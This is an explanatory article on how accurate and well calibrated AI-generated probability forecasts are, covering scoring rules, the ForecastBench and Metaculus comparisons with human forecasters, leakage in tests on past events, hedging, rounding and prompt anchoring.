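# How reliable are AI-generated probabilities for hypothetical events?

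## What a probability forecast claims and how it is scored

A probability forecast expresses how likely a specified event is as a number from 0 to 1. Weather services and bookmakers have issued such forecasts for generations. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce them on request for almost any event a user can describe, including events that may never happen and that nobody will be able to check. Suppose a risk assessor asks one of these models how likely a professional with hazardous skills, such as a scientist trained to handle dangerous materials, is to defect. Defection here means deliberately using legitimately acquired skill or access to cause serious harm. The model answers "about 0.5%".

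### What the 0.5% could mean

Philosophers still disagree about what a probability statement means, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* surveys the main views. Two seem to fit the model's answer of 0.5%. On the first, a probability is a degree of belief, so someone who gives this answer is about as confident of a defection as of drawing the one marked ball from an urn of 200. On the second, it is a frequency, so about 5 out of 1,000 professionals of this sort defect.

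Neither reading fits well. The frequency reading requires a count of professionals, which the model has not made. The belief reading conflicts with Kauk's (2026) warning that "model outputs are not beliefs". In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment of humanity, which is comparably uncheckable. The median answer was 10%, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, which suggests that the figure at least partly repeats what people have already written.

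Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, avoids the difficulty by treating every probability as the output of a prediction method. Such a method reduces a situation to a few features and then applies a rule that turns those features into a number. His example is the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. They presumably placed her in the class of women with a particular genetic mutation and looked up how often women in that class fall ill. Other doctors might have chosen another class and told her another number, and neither number would have been a property of Jolie herself. A method's numbers are useful if they are accurate over sets of cases. A language model together with its prompt is a prediction method in this sense, so a risk assessor can use its output without deciding whether the model believes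 anything, relying instead on the method's record with similar cases.

The question about the professional has to be made definite before anyone can ask about a record, because it leaves the period, the population and the event unclear. If 0.5% is the chance of defection per year, and it stays constant, the chance over a forty-year career is about 18% (1 − 0.995<sup>40</sup>). If 0.5% is the chance over the whole career, the yearly chance is roughly 1 in 8,000. In a population of 100,000 people, the first reading implies about 500 defections a year and the second 12 or 13. The answer also depends on whether the population is everyone with a degree in the field or only those with current access to a secured laboratory. The chance that one given member defects is far smaller than the chance that somebody in the group does. An assessor who counts failed attempts, or plans that the police discover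 early, will also arrive at a higher number than one who counts only completed harm.

Careful forecasting studies define the event and the time period in advance, so readers know what a probability refers to even if they doubt its accuracy. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year.

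### How a model arrives at a number

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far, then picks one, usually with some randomness. A forecast can therefore be taken from the percentage the model writes in its answer, called the stated probability, or from the probabilities it assigns internally to tokens.

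Most forecasting research uses stated probabilities. If the answer contains "I estimate a 20% chance", the researcher records 0.2, as Dai, Teehan and colleagues describe in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026). Kauk's prompt required each model to return a probability, the two bounds of a 90% interval around it, a most likely cause and a brief explanation, in that order. Because the explanation comes after the number, it cannot have produced the number in a model that does no reasoning before it answers.

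Other prompts make the model reason first. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses one such prompt to estimate an attacker's chance of success at one step of an attack. The model must restate an analysis of the task, set reasonable bounds for the probability and settle on a specific estimate before it writes final, minimum and maximum values. Readers can inspect the extra text, but it may not change the estimate. Kauk queried every model at each of its available reasoning settings, and the estimate hardly changed between no reasoning and maximum reasoning. However, the upper bound of the interval was 2.7 percentage points higher at maximum reasoning than at medium.

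Because the model picks tokens partly at random, the same prompt can yield 0.3% on one run and 1% on the next. Averaging several runs removes part of this noise. Kauk measured the share of variation in the answers that came from lasting differences between models and settings rather than chance differences between runs. It was 0.54 for a single run and 0.85 for the mean of five. This is a good reason never to rely on one run, but it concerns only repeatability, since averaging does not remove a bias that every run shares.

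Researchers also average forecasts from different models, hoping that the models' errors differ. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the best-known case, a tournament in which an ensemble of twelve models forecast about as accurately as a crowd of 925 people. The tournament had few questions, as Karger, Chen and colleagues noted in *ForecastBench* (2024), so a real gap between the models and the crowd could have gone unnoticed.

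A model's knowledge stops at some date before its release. A forecasting system can make up for this with retrieval, which means searching the news and adding what it finds to the prompt. Retrieval helps most with events that get a lot of news coverage, such as elections and product launches. It helps less with estimating the rate at which members of a profession defect, because that gets much less coverage.

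In most such systems, the model reads all the evidence together and writes a number. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) splits the task. Its system starts from a prior probability, shows the model one piece of evidence at a time, and asks only how strongly that piece supports each outcome. It then combines the answers with the prior using a fixed formula, Bayes' rule. With a prior of 0.5%, the odds of the event are 1 to 199. If a report is four times as likely to appear when the event is coming as when it is not, the odds rise to 4 to 199, a probability of about 2%. The system groups items by source and keeps one from each group, so that an article repeating another is not counted as new evidence. An analyst can delete any item and see how much the forecast changes.

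An analyst can also compute a forecast from the probabilities a model assigns to possible words, instead of using the percentage it writes. Some vendors let users see the logarithm of each token's probability. The analyst asks a yes-or-no question and looks at the probabilities for the first word of the reply. If the model assigns 0.03 to "Yes" and 0.57 to "No", with the rest spread over other words, the analyst rescales the two to sum to 1 and obtains a forecast of 0.05. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses this procedure for models that answer at once, and uses stated probabilities instead for models that reason first. A variant in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) averages the token probabilities over the whole generated answer.

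It is unclear whether any of these quantities is a forecast. According to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), a token's probability may approximate how often that token would appear if one sent the same query many times. That frequency describes the model's answers, and it depends on the world only through what the model learned in training. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) makes the same distinction between certainty about a word and the probability of an event. For example, a model asked how likely a fair coin is to land heads may assign a probability close to 100% to the answer "50%".

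### How to score a forecast

A question resolves when the world shows whether the event happened. Until then a forecast of it has no score. Afterwards the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

The score for a set of questions is the mean of the squared errors. A perfect score is zero, and a forecaster who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. Forecasters cannot expect to improve their score by stating a probability they don't believe. If a forecaster thinks the chance is *p* but states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term doesn't depend on *q*, and the first is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

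Averaging runs also helps because the error is squared. If one run yields 0% and another 100%, their Brier scores average 0.5 whether or not the event happens, while their mean forecast of 50% scores 0.25. In practice the gains are smaller. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) built a forecasting system at the investment firm Bridgewater and, in *AIA Forecaster*, tested it on ForecastBench, the question set of Karger and colleagues. The mean of ten runs scored 0.1140, against 0.1182 for a single run. Removing the news search worsened the score from 0.1140 to 0.1230.

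The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so lower is better. It penalizes confident errors far more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the logarithmic score is 4.6 and the Brier score is 0.980. After a forecast of 0.1%, they are 6.9 and 0.998. If the forecast was zero, the logarithmic score is infinite. Some studies report both measures. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), for example, gives Brier scores for 12 models and compares their logarithmic scores with those of a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs.

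Both scores combine calibration and discrimination, which a risk assessor will want to see separately. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If forecasts are well calibrated, about 20% of the events given a 20% probability happen. Researchers measure miscalibration with expected calibration error. They group forecasts into bins (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), find the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Researchers usually measure it with AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't, with ties counting half. AUC is 0.5 for random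 guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

### Ten forecasts by hand

A company employs ten laboratory technicians. In January, two forecasters give a probability that each technician will leave by December. Ana looks up the base rate, which is how often technicians have left in the past. It is one in five a year, so she gives everyone 20%. Ben talks to the technicians, then gives 95% to four who seemed restless and 5% to the other six. By December, two of the four he thought were likely to leave have left, and nobody else has.

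| Technicians | Left? | Ana's forecast | Ana's squared error | Ben's forecast | Ben's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Yes | 20% | 0.64 each | 95% | 0.0025 each |
| 3 and 4 | No | 20% | 0.04 each | 95% | 0.9025 each |
| 5 to 10 | No | 20% | 0.04 each | 5% | 0.0025 each |

Ana's errors add up to 1.60 and Ben's to 1.825, so their Brier scores are 0.1600 and 0.1825. Ana wins, although she knows nothing about any individual technician. Ben's ranking is good, but he was nearly certain about four people and right about two. Suppose he had kept the ranking and written 50% where he wrote 95%:

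| Measure | Ana | Ben | Ben with 50% for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.1600 | 0.1825 | 0.1015 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.500 | 0.640 | 0.308 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| AUC (discrimination) | 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

Ben's corrected forecasts score much better than Ana's, even though hers are still better calibrated. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) makes the general point that a lower expected calibration error does not always mean a lower Brier score.

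A formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 explains Ben's 0.1825 by splitting the Brier score into three parts. The first depends only on how often the event happens, here 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and is the same for every forecaster. The formula then adds a penalty for miscalibration, which is 0 for Ana and 0.0825 for Ben, and subtracts a credit for sorting the cases into groups with different outcomes, which is 0 for Ana and 0.06 for Ben. (Murphy called this credit "resolution", which is unrelated to a question resolving.) Ben's penalty for overconfidence is larger than his credit for sorting, so he scores worse than Ana.

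Which forecaster is more useful to the company depends on the decision it is making. Ana's forecasts are better for setting a recruitment budget, because her ten probabilities sum to 2, the number who left, while Ben's sum to 4.1, but her forecasts don't help the company decide whom to offer a raise.

Language models can be in Ben's position. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a constant forecast of 15% on 500 questions had a Brier score of 0.127, better than every small model tested, even though all of the models discriminated well above chance. Giving one of them retrieved news raised its AUC slightly, from 0.707 to 0.722, but also raised its average forecast from 33% to 49%. Its Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250, the score for answering 50% to every question.

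### Questions that resolve and questions that do not

All of these measures need outcomes, which not every question has. Some questions resolve by a known date, such as whether a Democrat will win the 2028 US presidential election. Others resolve only if a condition is met. The median expert in the biorisk study, for example, raised the forecast from 0.3% to 1.5% a year, assuming that language models reach several specified capabilities. Such a forecast cannot be scored if its condition is not met. Still others are about what *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) treats as a latent rate, such as how often an attacker of given ability would succeed against a given target. These questions never resolve, because any single outcome is compatible with many such rates.

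The risk assessor's question could take any of these forms. It would resolve if it specified a workforce, a five-year period and an agreed definition of defection, although perhaps with only one case or none. But the model gave its 0.5% for "a professional with hazardous skills", without specifying who or by when, so nobody can ever score that forecast.

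## How accurate models are on questions that resolve

Language models have become much better at forecasting since 2024. In July 2025, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* found that the best models were still less accurate than expert human forecasters and perhaps as accurate as the average user of a forecasting site. By late 2026, the best systems were roughly as accurate as the experts, at least on questions that resolve within weeks or months.

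Most of the evidence comes from two ongoing competitions. ForecastBench compares models with superforecasters, people whose forecasts in tournaments have been unusually accurate. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares forecasting bots built on language models with its "Pro Forecasters", whom it selects for their record there.

### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, issues 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes by filling in templates from public time series, including share prices, economic statistics, Wikipedia tables and a database of political violence. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots in a particular 30-day period than its recent average. The other half are market questions, which the institute takes from four platforms where people trade or forecast: Manifold,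 Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One was whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

The models get some help, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* Prompts for dataset questions include a recent value of the series. On the main leaderboard, prompts for market questions include a recent market price, and teams may add news search, extra training or any other tool. A second leaderboard ranks models without tools or market prices.

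Forecasters on ForecastBench have answered different questions, so anyone who got easy ones would have a misleadingly good Brier score. The institute therefore adjusts for difficulty. For a market question, difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. If the price was 30%, a forecaster said 20%, and the event did not happen, the forecaster's error is 0.04 and the market's is 0.09. The adjusted score is the difference, −0.05, and a score below zero beats the market. Dataset questions have no price, so a statistical model uses everyone's scores to estimate how hard each question was and how good each forecaster is. The institute then shifts the scores back to the usual Brier scale and gives the two kinds of question equal weight.

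The human sample is small and old. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), recomputes the market scores from public data and counts 39 superforecasters, all of whom forecast on a single date in July 2024. Only 57 of their market questions have resolved, and these carry as much weight as 521 dataset questions. The newest models have answered none of the superforecasters' questions, so the institute compares the two groups indirectly, through older models that shared some questions with the superforecasters and others with later models.

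### The ForecastBench record

In the October 2025 update, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. GPT-4, released two years before GPT-4.5, scored 0.131. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, so the superforecasters' error was 68% lower than that baseline and GPT-4.5's was 60% lower. Models had already overtaken the general public, whose median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd in a year. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and projected that models would catch up with superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

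The next update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports a gap of 0.017. Two outside teams now shared second place. One, xAI, gave an early version of its Grok 4.20 model each question along with web search, and averaged eight forecasts. The other, the forecasting company Cassi AI, used a longer pipeline that broke each question into smaller ones, searched for news, filtered the results and collected forecasts from several models. Another model then read their reasoning and wrote the final forecast, which a model reviewed if it was far from the market price. The review improved Cassi's score by nearly 0.01, which is large relative to the remaining gap.

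In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system led the models, with a one-sided p-value of 0.41. This means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's submissions and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's, so none of these systems was statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters.

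A high p-value can mean that two forecasters are equally good, but it can also mean that there is too little data to tell them apart, which is a real possibility with 57 human market questions. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with a lead for the models. Still, Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions, and 17 submissions ranked above their median on a preliminary leaderboard of dataset questions.

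The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Until it publishes the results, every comparison with superforecasters on ForecastBench relies on forecasts that 39 people made in July 2024.

### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus avoids this problem by recruiting people every season to answer the same questions as the bots. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the method for early 2026. Ten Pros had three days to answer each of 99 questions, and the bots answered in the last hour and a half without seeing the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on other questions and combined their forecasts into a team forecast, usually by taking the median. It combined the Pros' forecasts the same way.

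The score for each yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability the bots gave the actual outcome to the probability the Pros gave it. For example, Metaculus asked whether Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl. The Pros gave a 78% chance that he would, and the bots gave 20%. Musk did not attend, so the bots had given the actual outcome 80% and the Pros 22%, and the bots scored about 129. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative average means the Pros did better.

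| Season | Bot team's average score | Equivalent gap in the probability given to the actual outcome | Pros ahead by more than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower | No |

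*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) has the newest result, a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the summer. The bots plainly improved between mid-2025 and early 2026. The small change since then could easily be noise, because one question like the Super Bowl one moves a 99-question average by 1.3 points, which is more than the gap in spring.

Individual bots do worse than the bot team. When Wilson ranked everyone separately, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. Combining bots helps only if the bots are good. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the team of ten. An assessor who averages several models should therefore choose them by their record rather than just add more.

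Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to anyone. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won it for the first time in September 2026, and others came second and fifth. A year earlier, the forecaster Robert de Neufville had written that models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (August 2026), he called the models close to human performance. By then he was working with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters.

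Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that one of the platform's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, inside the top 3%. Rank in the Cup depends partly on answering many questions, which takes a bot little effort. Only 54 people answered more than three quarters of the questions, and they included all 32 entrants ahead of the bot, so it was slightly below average compared with people who answered that many.

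*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, says that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. The team results fit "equal" well but don't support "beat", since the Pros have still not lost a season.

### The AIA Forecaster and tests on past events

Alur and colleagues made the first well-documented claim of parity earlier, in November 2025. In their AIA Forecaster, several agents (copies of a model that can take actions such as searching) research the same question independently, each choosing what to look up next based on what it has already found. A supervising model then examines where the agents disagree and reconciles their forecasts, and a statistical correction adjusts the combined forecast.

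On two ForecastBench rounds, the system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters' median 0.111. On a set of heavily traded markets, Alur and colleagues found that the system was less accurate than the market price, but a blend of the two was more accurate than the price alone, so the system had picked up something that traders had missed. They also tested it live on 64 markets in August 2025. It scored 0.1002, but 64 markets were too few to show whether it was more or less accurate than the market consensus.

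Metaculus notes that the system's Brier score in the live test became 3.6 times as large without search. That is about 0.36, which is worse than answering 50% to every question. Removing search reduced accuracy far more here than on the ForecastBench questions.

Alur and colleagues ran their test after the two ForecastBench rounds had resolved. Researchers like such tests because they can score thousands of forecasts in a day instead of waiting months, but the model may have access to the answers. Its training data may include news from after the event, and telling it to ignore what it knows does not work well. *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, which Metaculus cites, measured a 52% gap in Brier score when models had to pretend not to know. A search limited to old pages may also return one that somebody has since updated.

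The choice of test questions can give away the answers. Suppose a tester in 2026 collects resolved questions of the form "Will this happen before 2030?" All of them resolved Yes, because none can resolve No until 2030, so a model that always answers Yes would get a perfect score. Paleka and colleagues (2025) describe errors of this kind in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* and warn that good results on such tests may not carry over to real forecasting.

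Alur and colleagues found leaks in 1.65% of search results. Even this small share could matter, because their system led the superforecasters by only 0.003. If leaks lowered its error by 0.2 on 1.5% of the questions, they would account for the whole lead. Nobody knows whether they did, since a leaked page does not always change a forecast.

An earlier claim that an AI system beat the human crowd has held up less well. A system by Phan and colleagues scored 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the crowd (lower is better). It was ahead only after a statistical correction that its builders did not apply to the crowd's forecasts, and an informal attempt to reproduce the result on other questions failed.

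A model can have an advantage on questions about past events even when no answers leak. The forecasting company FutureSearch found no sign in a sample of searches that the answers to its test questions had leaked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But the model's training data ran closer to the events than its rivals' did, so it had more information about recent news and could search more precisely. ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments use questions about future events, so their results take longer to arrive but are much easier to trust.

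### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, is the most persistent critic of the parity claim. It has a commercial interest in the outcome, but readers can check its arguments against the data.

One argument is that the questions suit machines. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, notes that dataset questions come with long histories, clear base rates and quick feedback. On market questions, which are closer to what its clients ask, the superforecasters then led by 80.3 to 75.8. (These figures are on the Brier Index, a newer ForecastBench scale on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.) That lead disappeared within three months, and by August, according to Dominus, Cassi's system was ahead by 76.6 to 75.6.

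In July, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that many market questions are effectively dataset questions, such as whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo or whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. This is true of some of the questions, but it does not explain the results at Metaculus, where staff write questions on politics, law, business and science and the bots also nearly tied.

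Good Judgment also objects to the human baseline. The superforecasters of 2024 worked under time pressure, mostly alone, and with little chance to revise their forecasts. About eight answered each question, whereas the company normally assigns at least 16 and lets them argue and update. Its best teams might well beat the 2024 sample. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, one reader of the October update made the opposite complaint, that the benchmark compares a single model with the median of a crowd, which usually beats the crowd's individual members. Both points are right, so "parity with superforecasters" here means parity with the median of a small group working under time pressure.

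The difficulty adjustment could also have distorted the comparison. Dominus tested this for market questions by reweighting the scores to match the mix of questions that the superforecasters faced. Their score changed by only 0.0006, compared with their 0.0173 advantage over the market. However, their score on the published index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. The index depends on the whole pool of questions, so only scores from the same date are comparable.

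For a risk assessor, the most important objection is that models may be copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts on market questions had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and on 26 of 122 questions it returned the price itself. Dominus calculated that a forecaster who did this every time would score 70.9 on the Brier Index. ForecastBench's own test models scored 68.1 when given the price. Without it, they scored 51.5, barely better than always answering 50%. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

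Some of this evidence counts less against the models than it seems to. The superforecasters also saw the market prices and mentioned them in their explanations. The models that scored 51.5 had neither prices nor news, so their score does not show how well a full system could do without prices. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts, so the bots cannot have copied them, though they could look up market prices elsewhere. Still, a good score on market questions is partly due to the market, and some hypothetical events, such as a laboratory scientist defecting, have no market.

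Good Judgment's other evidence is a Financial Times test on interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. An AI system did about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says the superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 rate cut, they gave it a 100% probability, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI fell below 90%. This is weak evidence of better judgment. For a single event that happens, a 100% forecast improves on a 92% forecast by only 0.0064 on the Brier score. If the Federal Reserve had held rates, the superforecasters would have received an infinite penalty under logarithmic scoring.

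### What the question sets contain and lack

Accuracy varies with the kind of question, though the samples are often small. In spring 2026, the Metaculus bots beat the Pros by 3.47 points on numeric questions, such as the price of petrol, but lost by 2.51 points on yes-or-no questions and 5.02 on multiple-choice ones. There were only nine multiple-choice questions, and Metaculus advises against putting much weight on the breakdown. On ForecastBench, models caught up on dataset questions in May 2026 and on market questions later.

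Both human and AI forecasters have done badly at predicting progress in AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, in the summer of 2026 the best people and the best systems gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, that year. The post lists this as one of several forecasts that were too low. Forecasting well usually means starting from the base rate and adjusting a little, which fails when the rate is changing fast. Such errors are also correlated, so one mistaken assumption can spoil every forecast in the field. A risk assessor who wants to know how AI will change the number of attackers also has to forecast AI progress.

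Nearly all of the scored questions have short horizons. Those in the spring Metaculus tournament resolved within about five months. ForecastBench includes questions that run for up to ten years, but mostly the shortest have resolved. The scored questions also concern publicly recorded matters, because otherwise nobody could settle them. Many are close to settled when the models see them. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

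The events are also fairly common. A third of the yes-or-no questions in the spring tournament resolved Yes, so a few hundred questions are enough to rank forecasters. If each event had a 0.5% chance instead, only one or two in a few hundred would happen, and a forecaster who said 0.1% would score almost the same as one who said 1%.

In every competition, the models also answer questions that someone else wrote. Good Judgment reports that when it asked models to write forecasting questions in its own trials, they assumed data that did not exist and left the resolution criteria ambiguous. An assessor who asks only about "a professional with hazardous skills" leaves the model to define the question, and none of the scores above measure how well it does that.

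An assessor could instead write a question that resolves after some years, but by then nobody would still be using the model that was tested. The systems that matched human experts in 2026 had been well behind them a year earlier.

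## Why a model's stated percentages can mislead

A forecasting system can match experts on average and still give misleading percentages. Events that a model rates at 70% may happen 60% or 80% of the time. The model may also give the same event 55% on the next run, or if the prompt happens to mention another number. Researchers can partly correct these errors if they have past forecasts with known outcomes.

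### Calibration in older and newer models

In *Introducing FORECAST*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) collected 2,256 resolved questions from Metaculus and tested 16 language models on some of them. The models in this early work were poorly calibrated, and the more accurate ones were not always better calibrated. On the same yes-or-no questions, GPT-2 XL was right 71% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 68%, but GPT-2 XL had a calibration error of 0.42 and Qwen 0.25, on a scale like the Brier score.

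This is weak evidence about current systems. All 16 models were small, and the oldest dated from 2019. Most of them could not produce usable percentages, so Yuan and colleagues calculated confidence from token probabilities instead. One model often answered yes-or-no questions with long strings of zeros. The benchmark also compares a model's confidence with a target derived from the Metaculus crowd's forecast rather than with outcomes. For yes-or-no questions, this target never exceeds 73%, even when the crowd was certain and right, so an equally certain model looks overconfident.

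Larger and newer models do better but still make sizeable errors. Dai and colleagues collected stated probabilities on 1,614 questions that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. The expected calibration error was 0.164 for Qwen3-8B and 0.104 for Claude Sonnet 4, so Claude's percentages differed from the observed frequencies by about ten points on average. The system in Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) had an error of 0.083, but it could search the web and see market prices. With only 154 outcomes, even a perfectly calibrated system would also show some error by chance.

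Models' confidence is also still only loosely linked to their accuracy. When Dai and colleagues asked models how confident they were in their own forecasts, the answers were a poor guide to the size of the errors. Disagreement between repeated runs was a better guide.

### How later training changes confidence

Developers first train a language model to predict text, scoring it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This is the same logarithmic score used to evaluate forecasts. Because the score is strictly proper, it favours token probabilities that match real frequencies in text.

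Developers then train the model further to make it an assistant, using either human ratings or answers that a program can check. This training may not reward honest probabilities. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns nothing, the model loses no points by claiming 99% confidence every time.

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and Tian and colleagues (2023) found that models' confidence could be well calibrated. These studies are now mainly of historical interest, because they tested older models and used "confidence" to mean the chance that a model had correctly answered a question whose answer was already known. A perfect system could be 100% confident on such questions, but not on most questions about the future.

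In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the choice of reward. They trained Qwen3-8B on questions such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. The model had to name an answer and give the probability *q* that it was right. A correct answer scores 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one scores −*q*², so a model that always gives a probability of zero scores zero. A model that states 90% but is right only 30% of the time averages −0.27, while one with the same accuracy that states 30% would average 0.09.

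Rewarding accuracy alone pushed the model's score below zero, so its confidence was worse than useless. Rewarding only that score fixed the calibration, but the model then answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of cases. Adding the two rewards together cut this to about 4% and gave the best results overall.

Later training can also improve calibration. Yuan and colleagues compared the model OLMo-7B before and after its developers trained it to follow instructions, and its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.38. However, the earlier version got only 21% of yes-or-no questions right, far worse than guessing, so the gain may have come largely from learning to answer in the requested format.

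### Hedging and overconfidence

Alur and colleagues report that models hedge by giving probabilities too close to 50%. An event with a true probability of 85% might get a forecast of 60%. The researchers suspect that training on human ratings teaches models to be cautious, but did not test this.

Alur and colleagues give the example of a question about whether César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. OpenAI's o3 calculated that the record, which had stood for 14 years, had a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week. It then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknown risks. That change may have been reasonable, since the month included the Paris Olympics. A single forecast rarely shows whether a model is hedging. Better evidence of hedging is that the system's scores improved when they pushed all of its forecasts away from 50%.

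Dai and colleagues instead found that the stated percentages in their test were overconfident, meaning too close to 0% or 100%. Forecasts taken from the probabilities of the words "Yes" and "No" were worse. For Llama 3.3 70B, the expected calibration error was 0.119 for stated percentages and 0.265 for forecasts from word probabilities. The model wrote out its reasoning before choosing a word, and by the end of an argument for one side, almost all of the probability was on that side.

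The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Dai and colleagues looked at single answers, whereas Alur and colleagues corrected the average of ten, and averaging pulls forecasts towards the middle. If five runs give 95% and five give 55%, the mean is 75%, even if the five confident runs found decisive evidence that the others missed. Groups of people have the same problem. The superforecasters' median forecasts also improved when Alur and colleagues moved them away from 50%, and the best adjustment was almost exactly the one they used for their own system. A risk assessor therefore can't assume that a model's number is too moderate or too extreme without knowing how the system produced it.

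Hedging by a point or two barely matters at 60%, but it turns 0.5% into 1.5% or 2.5%. Some systems hedge by design. Murphy's software limits submitted forecasts to between 2% and 98%, so it could never return the 0.5% from the question about the professional.

### Round numbers

Models also tend to write round numbers, as people do, probably because most percentages in their training text are round. In the middle of the scale, this is almost harmless. The expected Brier score rises by the square of the gap between the stated and true probabilities, so rounding to the nearest 5% adds at most 0.025², or about 0.0006, per question, which is barely detectable in tests on resolved questions.

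For rare events, rounding can change the stated probability severalfold. For example, a model whose reasoning supports 0.3% might write 0.1% or 1% because those figures are more familiar.

### Sensitivity to the prompt

A model's stated percentage can shift towards a number in the prompt. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, studied this with 4,974 resolved questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best of their four language models had a Brier score 25% worse than that of the recalibrated existing forecasts. Combining the models with the existing forecasts still improved the score by 3.35%.

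This benefit depends on the model forecasting independently of the existing estimate. Tiwari and colleagues calculated the most that mixing in a model's forecasts could improve the Brier score. The maximum was 0.00153 when the model had not seen the existing forecast and 0.00072 when it had. Both improvements are small, but showing the model the forecast cut the possible gain by more than half. An assessor who writes "last year we estimated 0.5%" in the prompt can expect an answer near 0.5%, which is not an independent second opinion.

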